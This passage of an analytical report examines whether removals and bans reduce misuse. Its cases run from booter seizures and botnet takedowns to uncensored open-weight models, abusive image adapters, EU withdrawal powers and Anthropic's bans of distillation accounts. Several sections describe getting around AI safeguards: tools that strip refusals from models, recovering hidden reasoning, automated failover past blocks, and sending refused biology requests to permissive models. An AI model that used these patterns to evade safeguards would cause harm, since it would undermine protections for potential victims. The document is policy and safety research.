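Collier and colleagues estimated that attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. The effect varied by country. Attacks on the United States fell by 49%, while attacks on France did not change significantly, possibly because customers there use French-language booters. Two of the three largest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Vu and colleagues later wrote that attacks recovered in about six weeks after both the 2018 and 2023 seizures, but Collier and colleagues had estimated ten weeks for 2018.

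*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at two internet providers and an exchange point, where networks connect to each other. The researchers had bought attacks on their own equipment from four attack-for-hire sites to learn what the traffic looked like. After the seizures, there was a sharp fall in requests to the servers that such sites use to bounce traffic onto victims. At the exchange point, one type of request dropped to less than a third of its earlier level. But the study found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack.

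They concluded that seizing a booter's website doesn't help victims, because the badly configured servers stay online for others to use. The requests they counted could also include scans and other traffic that never led to an attack, so fewer requests don't necessarily mean fewer attacks.

Kopp and colleagues may have found a smaller effect because they used only four months of data and ignored seasonal changes, as Collier and colleagues suggest. Another possible reason is that attacks were already unusually low before the seizures. According to Collier and colleagues' model, attacks were about 40% below trend for eight weeks from late October 2018, around the time the creators of Mirai, a large botnet, were sentenced. Kopp and colleagues took their "before" figures from the 30 or 40 days leading up to the seizures, all within those eight weeks. If attacks were 40% below trend before the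 seizures and 32% below it afterwards, a simple comparison would show a rise of about 13%.

The 32% estimate is also harder to interpret because attacks were already low when the FBI acted, so the seizures may have prolonged an existing slump instead of causing a new one. However, the booters' own published totals dropped sharply at the time of the seizures, and an unusual number of booters closed that week, which is evidence that the seizures had a real effect.

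Kopp and colleagues also found that one booter had prepared for a seizure by registering a spare domain in June 2018 and leaving it unused. Three days after the FBI seized the old domain, the new one was among the world's million most visited sites, and the researchers' old login still worked. Its operator could therefore keep the existing accounts, unlike the many operators who erased their records in 2022.

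### Closing the places where customers look

The longest effect that Collier and colleagues found came from HackForums banning booter adverts in October 2016 and closing the section where people compared and recommended booters. Attacks were about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, although several arrests in the previous two months may have contributed. When police took down Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% for only three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

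From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts to reach potential customers before they found a booter. The adverts appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not appear. They scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend.

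| Period | UK trend | US trend |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks on the UK stopped growing while attacks on the US grew faster. Comparing the two countries gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison for one, because a change that affected attack-for-hire sites everywhere should have shown up in both. The comparison relies on people mostly attacking targets in their own country, which is plausible for gamers.

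Another event specific to the UK could explain the six months without growth in attacks there. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old who had worked with vDOS, another booter, in the same month as the adverts began. But in the model, that sentence affected UK attacks for only three weeks, which is too short to explain the six months. Attacks on the UK began to rise again in August, soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries later had mixed results.

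The adverts probably worked by discouraging new customers, since the UK total stayed level rather than falling. A booter's owner can't undo that by moving to a new domain.

### Spam and malware networks

Replacement is different for botnets because the hijacked machines keep running after a takedown, so the operator mainly needs to regain control of them. In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after the Washington Post showed them evidence of abuse by its customers. The servers that controlled six major botnets went offline, and spam fell worldwide within a day.

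Estimates of how much spam fell after the McColo shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%, according to the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, which measured a fall of about 60%. The low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar problem at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, one of its filters had rejected 900,000 emails to addresses that didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day, a fall of 94%. Other filters recorded a much smaller change, so the takedown's apparent success depended on which filter's data was used.

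McColo got back online for a few hours through another carrier, and Spamhaus saw the hijacked machines sending spam again during that time. After the carrier cut McColo off, spam took longer to recover. Hines (2009), in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*, reported that by the second half of March, four months after the shutdown, Google's email-security division was seeing as much spam as before. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam had fully recovered.

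Later takedowns had more varied results. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations for a year, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software.

| Malware | Action in late 2015 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dridex, which steals bank details | Police redirected its domains to servers they controlled | Its network grew during the operation and shrank from March 2016 |
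| Dorkbot, which steals data and spreads other malware | Police and companies redirected domains and seized servers | Activity dropped briefly, with no visible lasting effect |
| Upatre, which installs other malware | Police arrested the operators of Dyre, malware that Upatre installed | Activity fell sharply, then moved to new domains in the spring |

Dridex may have grown because its operators were retaliating or moving to backup servers. Or police may have redirected the wrong part of the network, since the servers that control infected computers may not be the ones that spread the malware. Ife and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right because they had no comparison group and few details of what the police had done. They cite an earlier study of spam botnets in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and the effects lasted longest when the takedown included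 a seizure.

Ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, can also recover quickly. Vu and colleagues note that the LockBit group reappeared a week after an international police operation against it in 2024.

### The attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms

A takedown can fail even when companies cooperate for months. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns, especially against transgender and disabled people. In August 2022 a member's false report sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. She started a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum, and *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the results.

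On 3 September Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum against attacks that could knock it offline. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, took over and dropped it two days later. Other companies withdrew its domains and protection, and several of the internet's largest carriers blocked traffic to it. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Its owner restored it each time and eventually moved it to his own hosting company.

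The publicity made the forum more popular at first. Searches for its name rose sevenfold, and visits to its sites briefly doubled. While it was down, members talked on Telegram, but most went back as soon as it reopened. The campaigners had largely moved on by then. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen to about half their earlier levels.

Daily activity on the forum halved, which is a better measure of the takedown's effect than the share of users who left. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson report that about 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core users, who had written 80% of the posts. These figures exaggerate the effect because they cover all 57,589 people who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, and count anyone who didn't post after 3 September 2022 as having left. Many of those people must have stopped years earlier. The forum also gained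 1,488 new users, who soon posted about as often as the core members and were more abusive than them in their first few weeks.

Harassment may not have halved when the number of posts did, because a small group of committed members could do most of the harm. The researchers had no police reports or complaints from victims to check.

Kiwi Farms probably kept more of its audience than the seized booters because it lost less of what its users valued. Its owner had a full copy of ten years of posts, and its members knew each other and had no close substitute for the forum. He also regained the original address, which was again receiving almost all of the forum's traffic by late October. The police had permanently taken the booters' original addresses, and their customers could buy the same attacks elsewhere.

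## What happens to open-weight models after removal

Kiwi Farms came back partly because its owner had a full copy of the forum. Everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a full copy of its weights. The leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so some of the models that nobody can recall are very capable.

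Removal may still have some effect, because a few large websites host most of these models. Two studies from September 2026, one on language models and one on image generators, show how models spread between accounts and sites. Neither followed a group of removed models to see which ones people could still get later, so neither measures survival after removal.

### Copies of uncensored language models

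10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models published on Hugging Face, a large model-hosting site, between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 terms and checking the accounts of 15 known producers. They then used GPT-5 to sort the candidates, and it labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

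Most people who repackage these models don't make them. They take a published original and compress it so it runs on a home computer, often in several formats for different programs. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produced originals and at least 1,011 that redistributed them, and only 24% of the producers did both. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the most active made 2,905.

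From these figures, 10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". It inferred this from the number of copies, without checking whether copies of removed originals were still online. The average of 2.4 copies per original also doesn't show how many originals have no copy. If people had chosen which models to copy at random, about 9% of the originals would have none. If the copies followed a geometric distribution with the same average, which is more uneven, 29% would have none, and removing every original would take that share of the models off the site entirely. The true pattern is probably uneven, for reasons given below.

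Redistributors get models from the producers' public pages, so a site that removed an original before anyone repackaged it would also prevent the copies.

The counts are uncertain. GPT-5 classified each candidate once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The researchers also counted each repository as a separate copy, so one account offering the same model in two formats counts as two copies, even though closing the account would remove both. On the other hand, they didn't look at private collections or other model-hosting sites, which may have many more copies.

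The researchers could have tested the conclusion directly. After they collected their data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. That account had made 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs writes that these persist as downstream copies elsewhere, which may be true if other people had copied them, but it gives no count. Looking up the 936 models again would have shown how many were still available from someone else.

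### How many models would survive a clear-out

Suppose that Hugging Face tried to remove every uncensored model and found 90% of the copies. If each copy has the same chance q of removal, independently of the others, then a model with n copies, counting the original, stays available with probability:

1 − q^n

With q = 0.9 and n = 3.4, the result is 0.30, so a site that removed 90% of copies would leave about 30% of the models available from at least one address. If it removed 99%, about 3.4% of the models would remain available.

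The calculation uses the average number of copies for every model, but copying is very uneven. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 repackaged copies, an average of 9.4 each and 22% of all the copies in the study. The next table shows how much this unevenness matters when the site removes 90% of copies.

| How the copies are spread | Copies per model, counting the original | Models with at least one copy left |
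|---|---|---|
| No repackaging | 1 | 10% |
| Every model has the average number | 3.4 | 30% |
| One model in five has 12 repackaged copies and the rest have none | 13 or 1 | 23% |
| Every model has as many as that producer's | 10.4 | 66% |
| Average number, after the site closes the three largest redistributors | 2.1 | 20% |

Uneven copying lowers the share of models that survive, from 30% to 23% in the third row, because a thirteenth copy adds less to a model's chances than a second. But most of the survivors are heavily copied models, which are probably the ones people want. In that example, 75% of the heavily copied models survive, compared with 10% of the others. If demand for each model is proportional to its number of copies, about 59% of users would still find the model they wanted.

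The independence assumption is also doubtful because a few accounts hold so many copies. The three largest redistributors held 4,205 copies, more than the 3,471 originals, which were spread over at least 1,055 accounts. A site could therefore remove more repositories by closing three accounts than by deleting every original. If it overlooked the largest redistributor, up to 84% of the models could remain available there, assuming each of its 2,905 copies was of a different original.

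Closing large accounts would harm people who use their other models. One of the three accounts hosts more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which are on 10a Labs' list, so Hugging Face would have good reason to delete individual files instead. A redistributor who lost an account could also open another and upload the files again. The largest redistributor runs a partly automated service and has taken about 3,000 public requests, so it could probably rebuild its collection faster than someone working by hand, though nobody has measured how long that would take.

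### Making a new original

An automated tool released in late 2025 made it much easier to produce uncensored models. Before that, making one required understanding how a language model works internally. People published about 89 new original uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

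The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new originals in early 2026 to it, which would leave about 155 a month from other methods, compared with 89 before. Some of those 155 may also come from the tool, because a fifth of all originals have no information about how they were made.

Even if a site deleted every copy of an uncensored model, someone could cheaply make a similar one from the unmodified version, which the developer still offers lawfully. This makes removal less effective, and the copy calculation doesn't account for it. About 30% of the repositories in the study derive from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face couldn't remove Qwen itself without cutting off the many people who use it legitimately.

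New uncensored models don't always work well. About 41% of the repositories contain models with three to eight billion parameters, and uncensored models of about that size built the lowest-quality phishing pages in the tests described earlier. 10a Labs cites a study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with only 74% of unsafe requests.

### An archive of image models

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 image models whose creators advertised them for uses that major hosting sites prohibit or restrict. The models came from eight sites and dated from October 2022 to May 2026. About 95% were adapters, small add-on files that let an image generator reproduce a particular person, character or style.

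The researchers call all of these models harmful, but the category is broad. About 76% were for sexual or nude images, and 38% infringed intellectual property, often by copying fictional characters. The set included 935 models that imitated real people and 1,105 that placed minors in sexual contexts. GPT-5 also sorted these models, but two experts labelled a random sample of 500 for comparison. About 88% of GPT-5's harmful labels were correct, and it found 94% of the harmful labels the experts had assigned. These counts are more dependable than those of 10a Labs, though they include different versions of the same model and copies on different sites.

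More than a third of the models, 8,318, were on an archive site whose founders wanted to preserve what other sites remove. The archive publishes no content rules or takedown procedure. All of its entries come from other sites, most often Civitai, which had the largest number of harmful models in the study.

On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm after pressure from payment processors, and made content showing real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. The next day, a large number of Civitai models appeared on the archive, making up nearly half of all the harmful models that Wang and colleagues dated to that month.

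Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. The timing is striking, but it doesn't show who moved the models or why. The archive consists entirely of entries from other sites, so one bulk import by its supporters could explain the jump just as well as thousands of separate decisions by developers. Developers also kept using Civitai, where they published 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

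### Why 997 is not a survival rate

Of the 8,318 archived models, 997 (12%) had already disappeared from Civitai, where they were first published. Wang and colleagues describe these as banned models that remain accessible. The 12% is a share of the archive. It doesn't measure what proportion of banned models survive, because banned models that nobody archived aren't counted.

A survival rate would be the share of banned models that are still available. The 997 survivors would be about half of the total if Civitai had banned 2,000 models of these kinds, but 2% if it had banned 50,000. The 997 is also a minimum, because the researchers searched for 99 keywords and would have missed models with vaguer descriptions. The other 88% of the archived models were still on their original sites or had not been banned there, so most of the archive backed up models people could get elsewhere.

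Wang and colleagues report that 41% of the harmful models were mirrored, meaning one site had copied or listed them from another. That figure includes all 8,318 archive entries, which are mirrored by definition. Mirroring was much less common on the other seven sites, where only 1,442 of 15,629 models (9%) carried a label saying they came from elsewhere, though unlabelled copies could raise the true figure.

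The archive is also more fragile than its size suggests, because it links to most of its files on other sites rather than storing them. 31% of its entries have no direct link to a file, and 2,099 entries have at least one link to Hugging Face. The Hugging Face links point to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, which belong to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could break many download links by acting against those accounts, just as it could with the redistributors of language models.

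Finding the repositories is harder. Four-fifths have no description or an empty one, and Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations. Someone who comes across an unlabelled page of files has little reason to report it. Some supporters have also made duplicates. Two of the repositories hold the same 9,982 files, so deleting only one would leave all of those files available.

Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove. This should work well for identical files such as those in the two matching repositories, because one site could block a file as soon as another had banned it. It would be much less effective against the repackaged language models, since compressing a model produces a new file with a different hash. Sites would need another way to recognise those, such as records of which original each copy came from.

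### The ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, citing payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

By then the models had spread widely. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 of them, nearly all on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. That is an average of more than 400 downloads per model, so somebody probably still has a copy of nearly every one. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% imitated women. Some imitated celebrities, but others imitated Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

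Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed these models. Users were already organising on the chat service Discord to save copies, and the announcement sped them up. Some shared software for transferring models to Hugging Face in batches. Removal without notice would have given users less time to save copies, but it would also have been harsh on uploaders who had followed the old rules.

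404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models and that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. In July, a reporter searched Hugging Face for copies using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich.

This is closer to a survival rate than the 997 is, because the search started with deleted models, including those nobody had saved. It suggests that around 10% of the deleted models were publicly available two months later. The share would be about 15% if the number of deleted models was closer to the 33,804 that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted on Civitai that January. Either figure could be too low, because the reporter found only copies listed on a lookup site, and people may have shared others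 privately.

Even so, a survival rate of 10% or 15% is much lower than the claim that removal barely reduces availability would suggest. That claim was about language models, which have an established network of redistributors. Models of real people relied on volunteers working in a hurry, who may have saved the most popular ones first. If so, the surviving tenth could account for much more than a tenth of the abuse.

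Some of the copies stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to reporting cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A later Transformer investigation, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the users it had previously named still had accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. If a model is deleted but the account stays open, its owner can upload another model without creating a new identity.

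An earlier ban on Civitai shows that a rule achieves little without enforcement. The site has a marketplace where users pay others to make models and images. In August 2024 it banned requests there for depictions of real people, but Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that such requests continued. They identified 323 among the 4,847 requests posted from October 2023 to January 2025, both before and after the ban.

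Payments recorded on the marketplace give a rough idea of what a replacement costs. They averaged $5 to $6 across all kinds of requests, although some buyers paid more in private. Hawkins and colleagues report that making a model of a particular person can take as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Someone who loses access to one of these models can therefore replace it cheaply, but has to find a person willing to make a new one or learn to make it themselves.

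### Search, convenience and casual users

The clearest effect of the likeness ban was to make the models harder to find. The re-uploaded models had names such as "Test model", and nothing on their pages showed whom they imitated, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. To find one, a person had to know about the separate lookup site and enter the model's old name, old address or hash. Members of the Discord group could do that easily, but a curious teenager probably wouldn't know how. Customers of the seized booters had a similar problem when the sites reopened at addresses they didn't know.

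Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles like these prevent real harm even when determined people can get around them. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless once one unsafe model is public. Their main evidence comes from film and music piracy. They cite Smith (2023), who found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although the material was still online.

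The comparison is imperfect because a person who can't find a pirated film can pay to watch it legally, but there is no lawful way to buy a fake nude picture of a classmate. Some people who fail to find one tool will give up, but others will try a nudify app, which is easier to use. Kamachee and colleagues answer that many of the people who make these images are minors with little technical skill. This is plausible, and it would make the obstacles more effective than they are against a professional scammer. However, no study has counted the images people made before and after the ban.

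Events on the social network X suggest that convenience has a large effect on the amount of misuse. In late December 2025, users discovered that X's built-in AI model, Grok, would edit photographs of real people into sexualised images. It produced as many as 7,751 an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Open-weight models could already do this, so most of the extra images probably came from people who would not have installed one.

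Language models show a similar pattern. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications built on uncensored models and published on the code-sharing site GitHub. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before the automated tool multiplied the number of models and around the time a popular registry made them easy to install. About 43% of the applications mention this registry in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. One family of models, which the registry offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

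If convenience is driving this growth, removing that one family from the registry would slow new applications more than deleting hundreds of little-used originals. Existing installations would keep working, and developers could switch to another model in the registry, so the effect would depend on whether the operator also removed the obvious substitutes. Removal would also affect some harmless projects. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

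Removal works best where people use a model without downloading it. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 harmful image models available through two companies that run models on their own computers and charge for access. One company offered all but two of them. When such a company withdraws a model, every customer loses access at once, because none of them had the weights. Customers with powerful enough computers could download a copy from elsewhere, but the rest would need to find another service. The companies don't publish how often customers use each model, so the amount of abuse that withdrawing the models would prevent is unknown.

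Removed models may also become less useful with age. An adapter works only with a compatible image generator, so an archived adapter will lose much of its appeal as people move to newer generators, unless someone makes a new version. A ban that keeps new versions off the large sites could therefore become more effective over time, even though it doesn't remove archived copies.

Users don't always switch to a newer model, however. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2 of its Stable Diffusion image generator after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models on Civitai adapted from version 2 for sexual or other adult content, compared with 37,075 adapted from version 1. Filtering made version 2 less attractive for this purpose, but version 1 was still available, and many users kept using it.

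### What the EU can withdraw

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

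The power applies to providers, which the European Commission describes as people or organisations that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the market, whether or not they charge for it. This covers a company that publishes weights for free, even if it is outside the EU. People who only re-upload another company's model have not developed it, so they would not normally count as providers. Most of the image adapters that Wang and colleagues studied are probably too specialised to be general-purpose models.

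If asked to withdraw an open-weight model, the provider could delete its official download page and stop selling access to it. Businesses in the EU would probably stop using the model to avoid depending on something regulators had acted against. But the provider can't delete the copies on other people's computers or in redistributors' accounts. A recall makes sense for a car, which its owner can return to the manufacturer, but someone who wants a model for fraud or sexual abuse has no reason to give it up. Withdrawal would therefore affect lawful users more than abusers.

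Asking the provider for safer weights has the same weakness. The provider could publish a corrected version, but an abuser would keep using the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt updates.

Enforcement also starts later for models that were on the market before August 2025, in August 2027 rather than August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Many of the models behind today's uncensored versions are in this older group, so people will have been copying them for at least two years before the Commission can enforce a withdrawal. The detailed rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

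Speed will also be a problem for new models. If a dialogue with the provider became public, people could rush to save copies, as they did after Civitai's announcement. The Commission could reduce that risk by keeping early discussions confidential, but it could do little about people who had downloaded the model on the day of its release.

The Commission's power to restrict a model is much stronger before the weights are public. Many developers first offer a model through their own service, where they can still correct or withdraw it for everyone. If the Commission finds a serious risk at that stage, a restriction could stop the weights from getting out. A possible fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover also gives a large developer a reason to test a model for misuse before publishing it. The fine is much less of an incentive for a hobbyist with no turnover, who can remove the safeguards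 from a published model.

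## Case reports of account bans and AI-rewritten code

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can cut off an abuser by closing their account. Public evidence about such bans comes mostly from case reports that AI companies write themselves. These reports can show that a kind of misuse happened and how people did it, but not how common it is or what the abuser would have done if the account had stayed open.

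Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It has also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that sample leaves out everyone it failed to detect. If a banned user moves to another company's model, the first company usually can't see what happens next.

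### Rival labs and their replacement accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

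Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to detect. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Across the three campaigns, the average account handled about 670 exchanges. If a new account cost $5 (an invented figure), replacing each one after 670 exchanges would add less than a cent per exchange.

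A ban also can't take back the answers a lab has already collected. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still totaled more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

### Larger campaigns after February

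*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic indicated that it had cut off the access it knew about. By September, Anthropic had found copying by seven Chinese labs, including all three it had accused in February.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
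| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its total in the February report. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and Anthropic didn't say how long the earlier campaigns had lasted. Even so, the February bans didn't keep DeepSeek or Moonshot out. The campaigns might have been larger without the bans, but this can't be tested without a comparison group.

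Alibaba had prepared for bans by using two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to the second. Some booter operators similarly kept spare domains to prepare for takedowns. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. An account that lasted only one day at that rate would have handled more exchanges than the average account in the February report. To limit each account to 100 exchanges, Anthropic would have had to ban it within about three hours.

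Some of this switching is automatic. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe "automated failover between pathways during blocking attempts" in a joint advisory on Chinese labs' copying of American models. When a company blocks one route to its model, software sends the requests through another. Blocked users could then return almost immediately if another route already works.

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought some of its training data from vendors who had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. SenseTime didn't need its own account to get this data, so banning its accounts would not have stopped the sales.

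Anthropic reports roughly how quickly one other operator returned after a ban. This operator ran a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator's accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised where the requests came from. The operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models.

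### Making copied answers less useful

Anthropic also took measures that don't depend on closing accounts one at a time. In February it described new tools to detect copying, shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It now tries to identify the organisation behind a network so it can act against all its accounts together, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

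Anthropic has also made Claude summarise its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, so a rival learns less from each answer. In the replacement model, this lowers V, the gain from each item, whereas bans mainly impose the replacement cost, c. A smaller V can make copying unprofitable even if new accounts stay cheap. But Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to recover the full reasoning. It is working on further defences.

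Zhipu's campaign shows that a safeguard can protect one model while moving the problem to others. The lab tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff switch to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

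### Replies to the accusations

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for these claims. Anthropic says it identified the labs through network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The claims also support Anthropic's policy goals, since its February report uses them to argue for US limits on chip exports to China.

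Public replies have come mainly from the Chinese government. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the US agencies' claims are groundless and that distillation is a common practice. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment on an earlier accusation.

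Some independent researchers are also sceptical of US claims that Moonshot built its K3 model through distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they saw no evidence for the claims. Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg notes that the company paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

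Much of this dispute is about how far the labs' models depend on Claude and whether distillation is wrong. Whether the same operators returned matters more for judging bans. Anthropic is well placed to see that, because both the old and the new accounts used its service. It could still make mistakes, such as treating two customers of the same reseller as one operator.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. The 59.8 MB file contained 512,000 lines of code, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). People soon posted the code on GitHub and made forks, personal copies that stay linked to the repository they came from.

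Late that day, GitHub received a copyright notice from Anthropic. The notice focused on one repository with the leaked code and nearly 100 named forks, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. GitHub applied it to an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", as quoted in PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic then withdrew most of the notice, leaving one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the total.

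Some of the other 99% may have held leaked code that Anthropic hadn't listed, but many were legitimate forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains. PiunikaWeb (2026) gives the example of Theo, a developer whose fork contained none of the leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the removals were "not intentional" and that the company was working with GitHub to fix them. By 2 April he thought the problem was mostly solved, so some people may have lost access to their work for a day or two.

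GitHub gives some users about one business day to change disputed material before it disables their repository. This doesn't help users whose repositories never contained disputed material. GitHub does question some notices before acting on them. Anthropic had to revise an earlier notice about Claude Code after GitHub's staff asked for changes (Anthropic, 2025). Checking 8,100 repositories in the same way would have taken much longer, and the leaked code would have kept spreading in the meantime.

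Reports of the leak often used the 8,100 figure to measure how far the code had spread. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* describes the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports over 8,100 takedown requests, although the original notice named only about 100 repositories. Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks, so the figure partly reflects how far Anthropic's takedown overreached.

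Account bans can also harm innocent people. Anthropic reports that some attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a company's software use Claude, and use them for their own operations. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a political hacker used only stolen keys for a month. Disabling a stolen key stops the attacker from using it but can interrupt the owner's service until the owner installs a new key. The attacker can return by stealing another key, again without paying for the AI use.

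### Code rewritten by AI

While GitHub was removing copies, developers made new versions. heise online credits the Korean developer Sigrid Jin with Claw-Code, a Python rewrite of Claude Code's core made with the help of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It reportedly became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a programmer used AI to rewrite the leaked code in other languages, which kept it available despite the takedowns.

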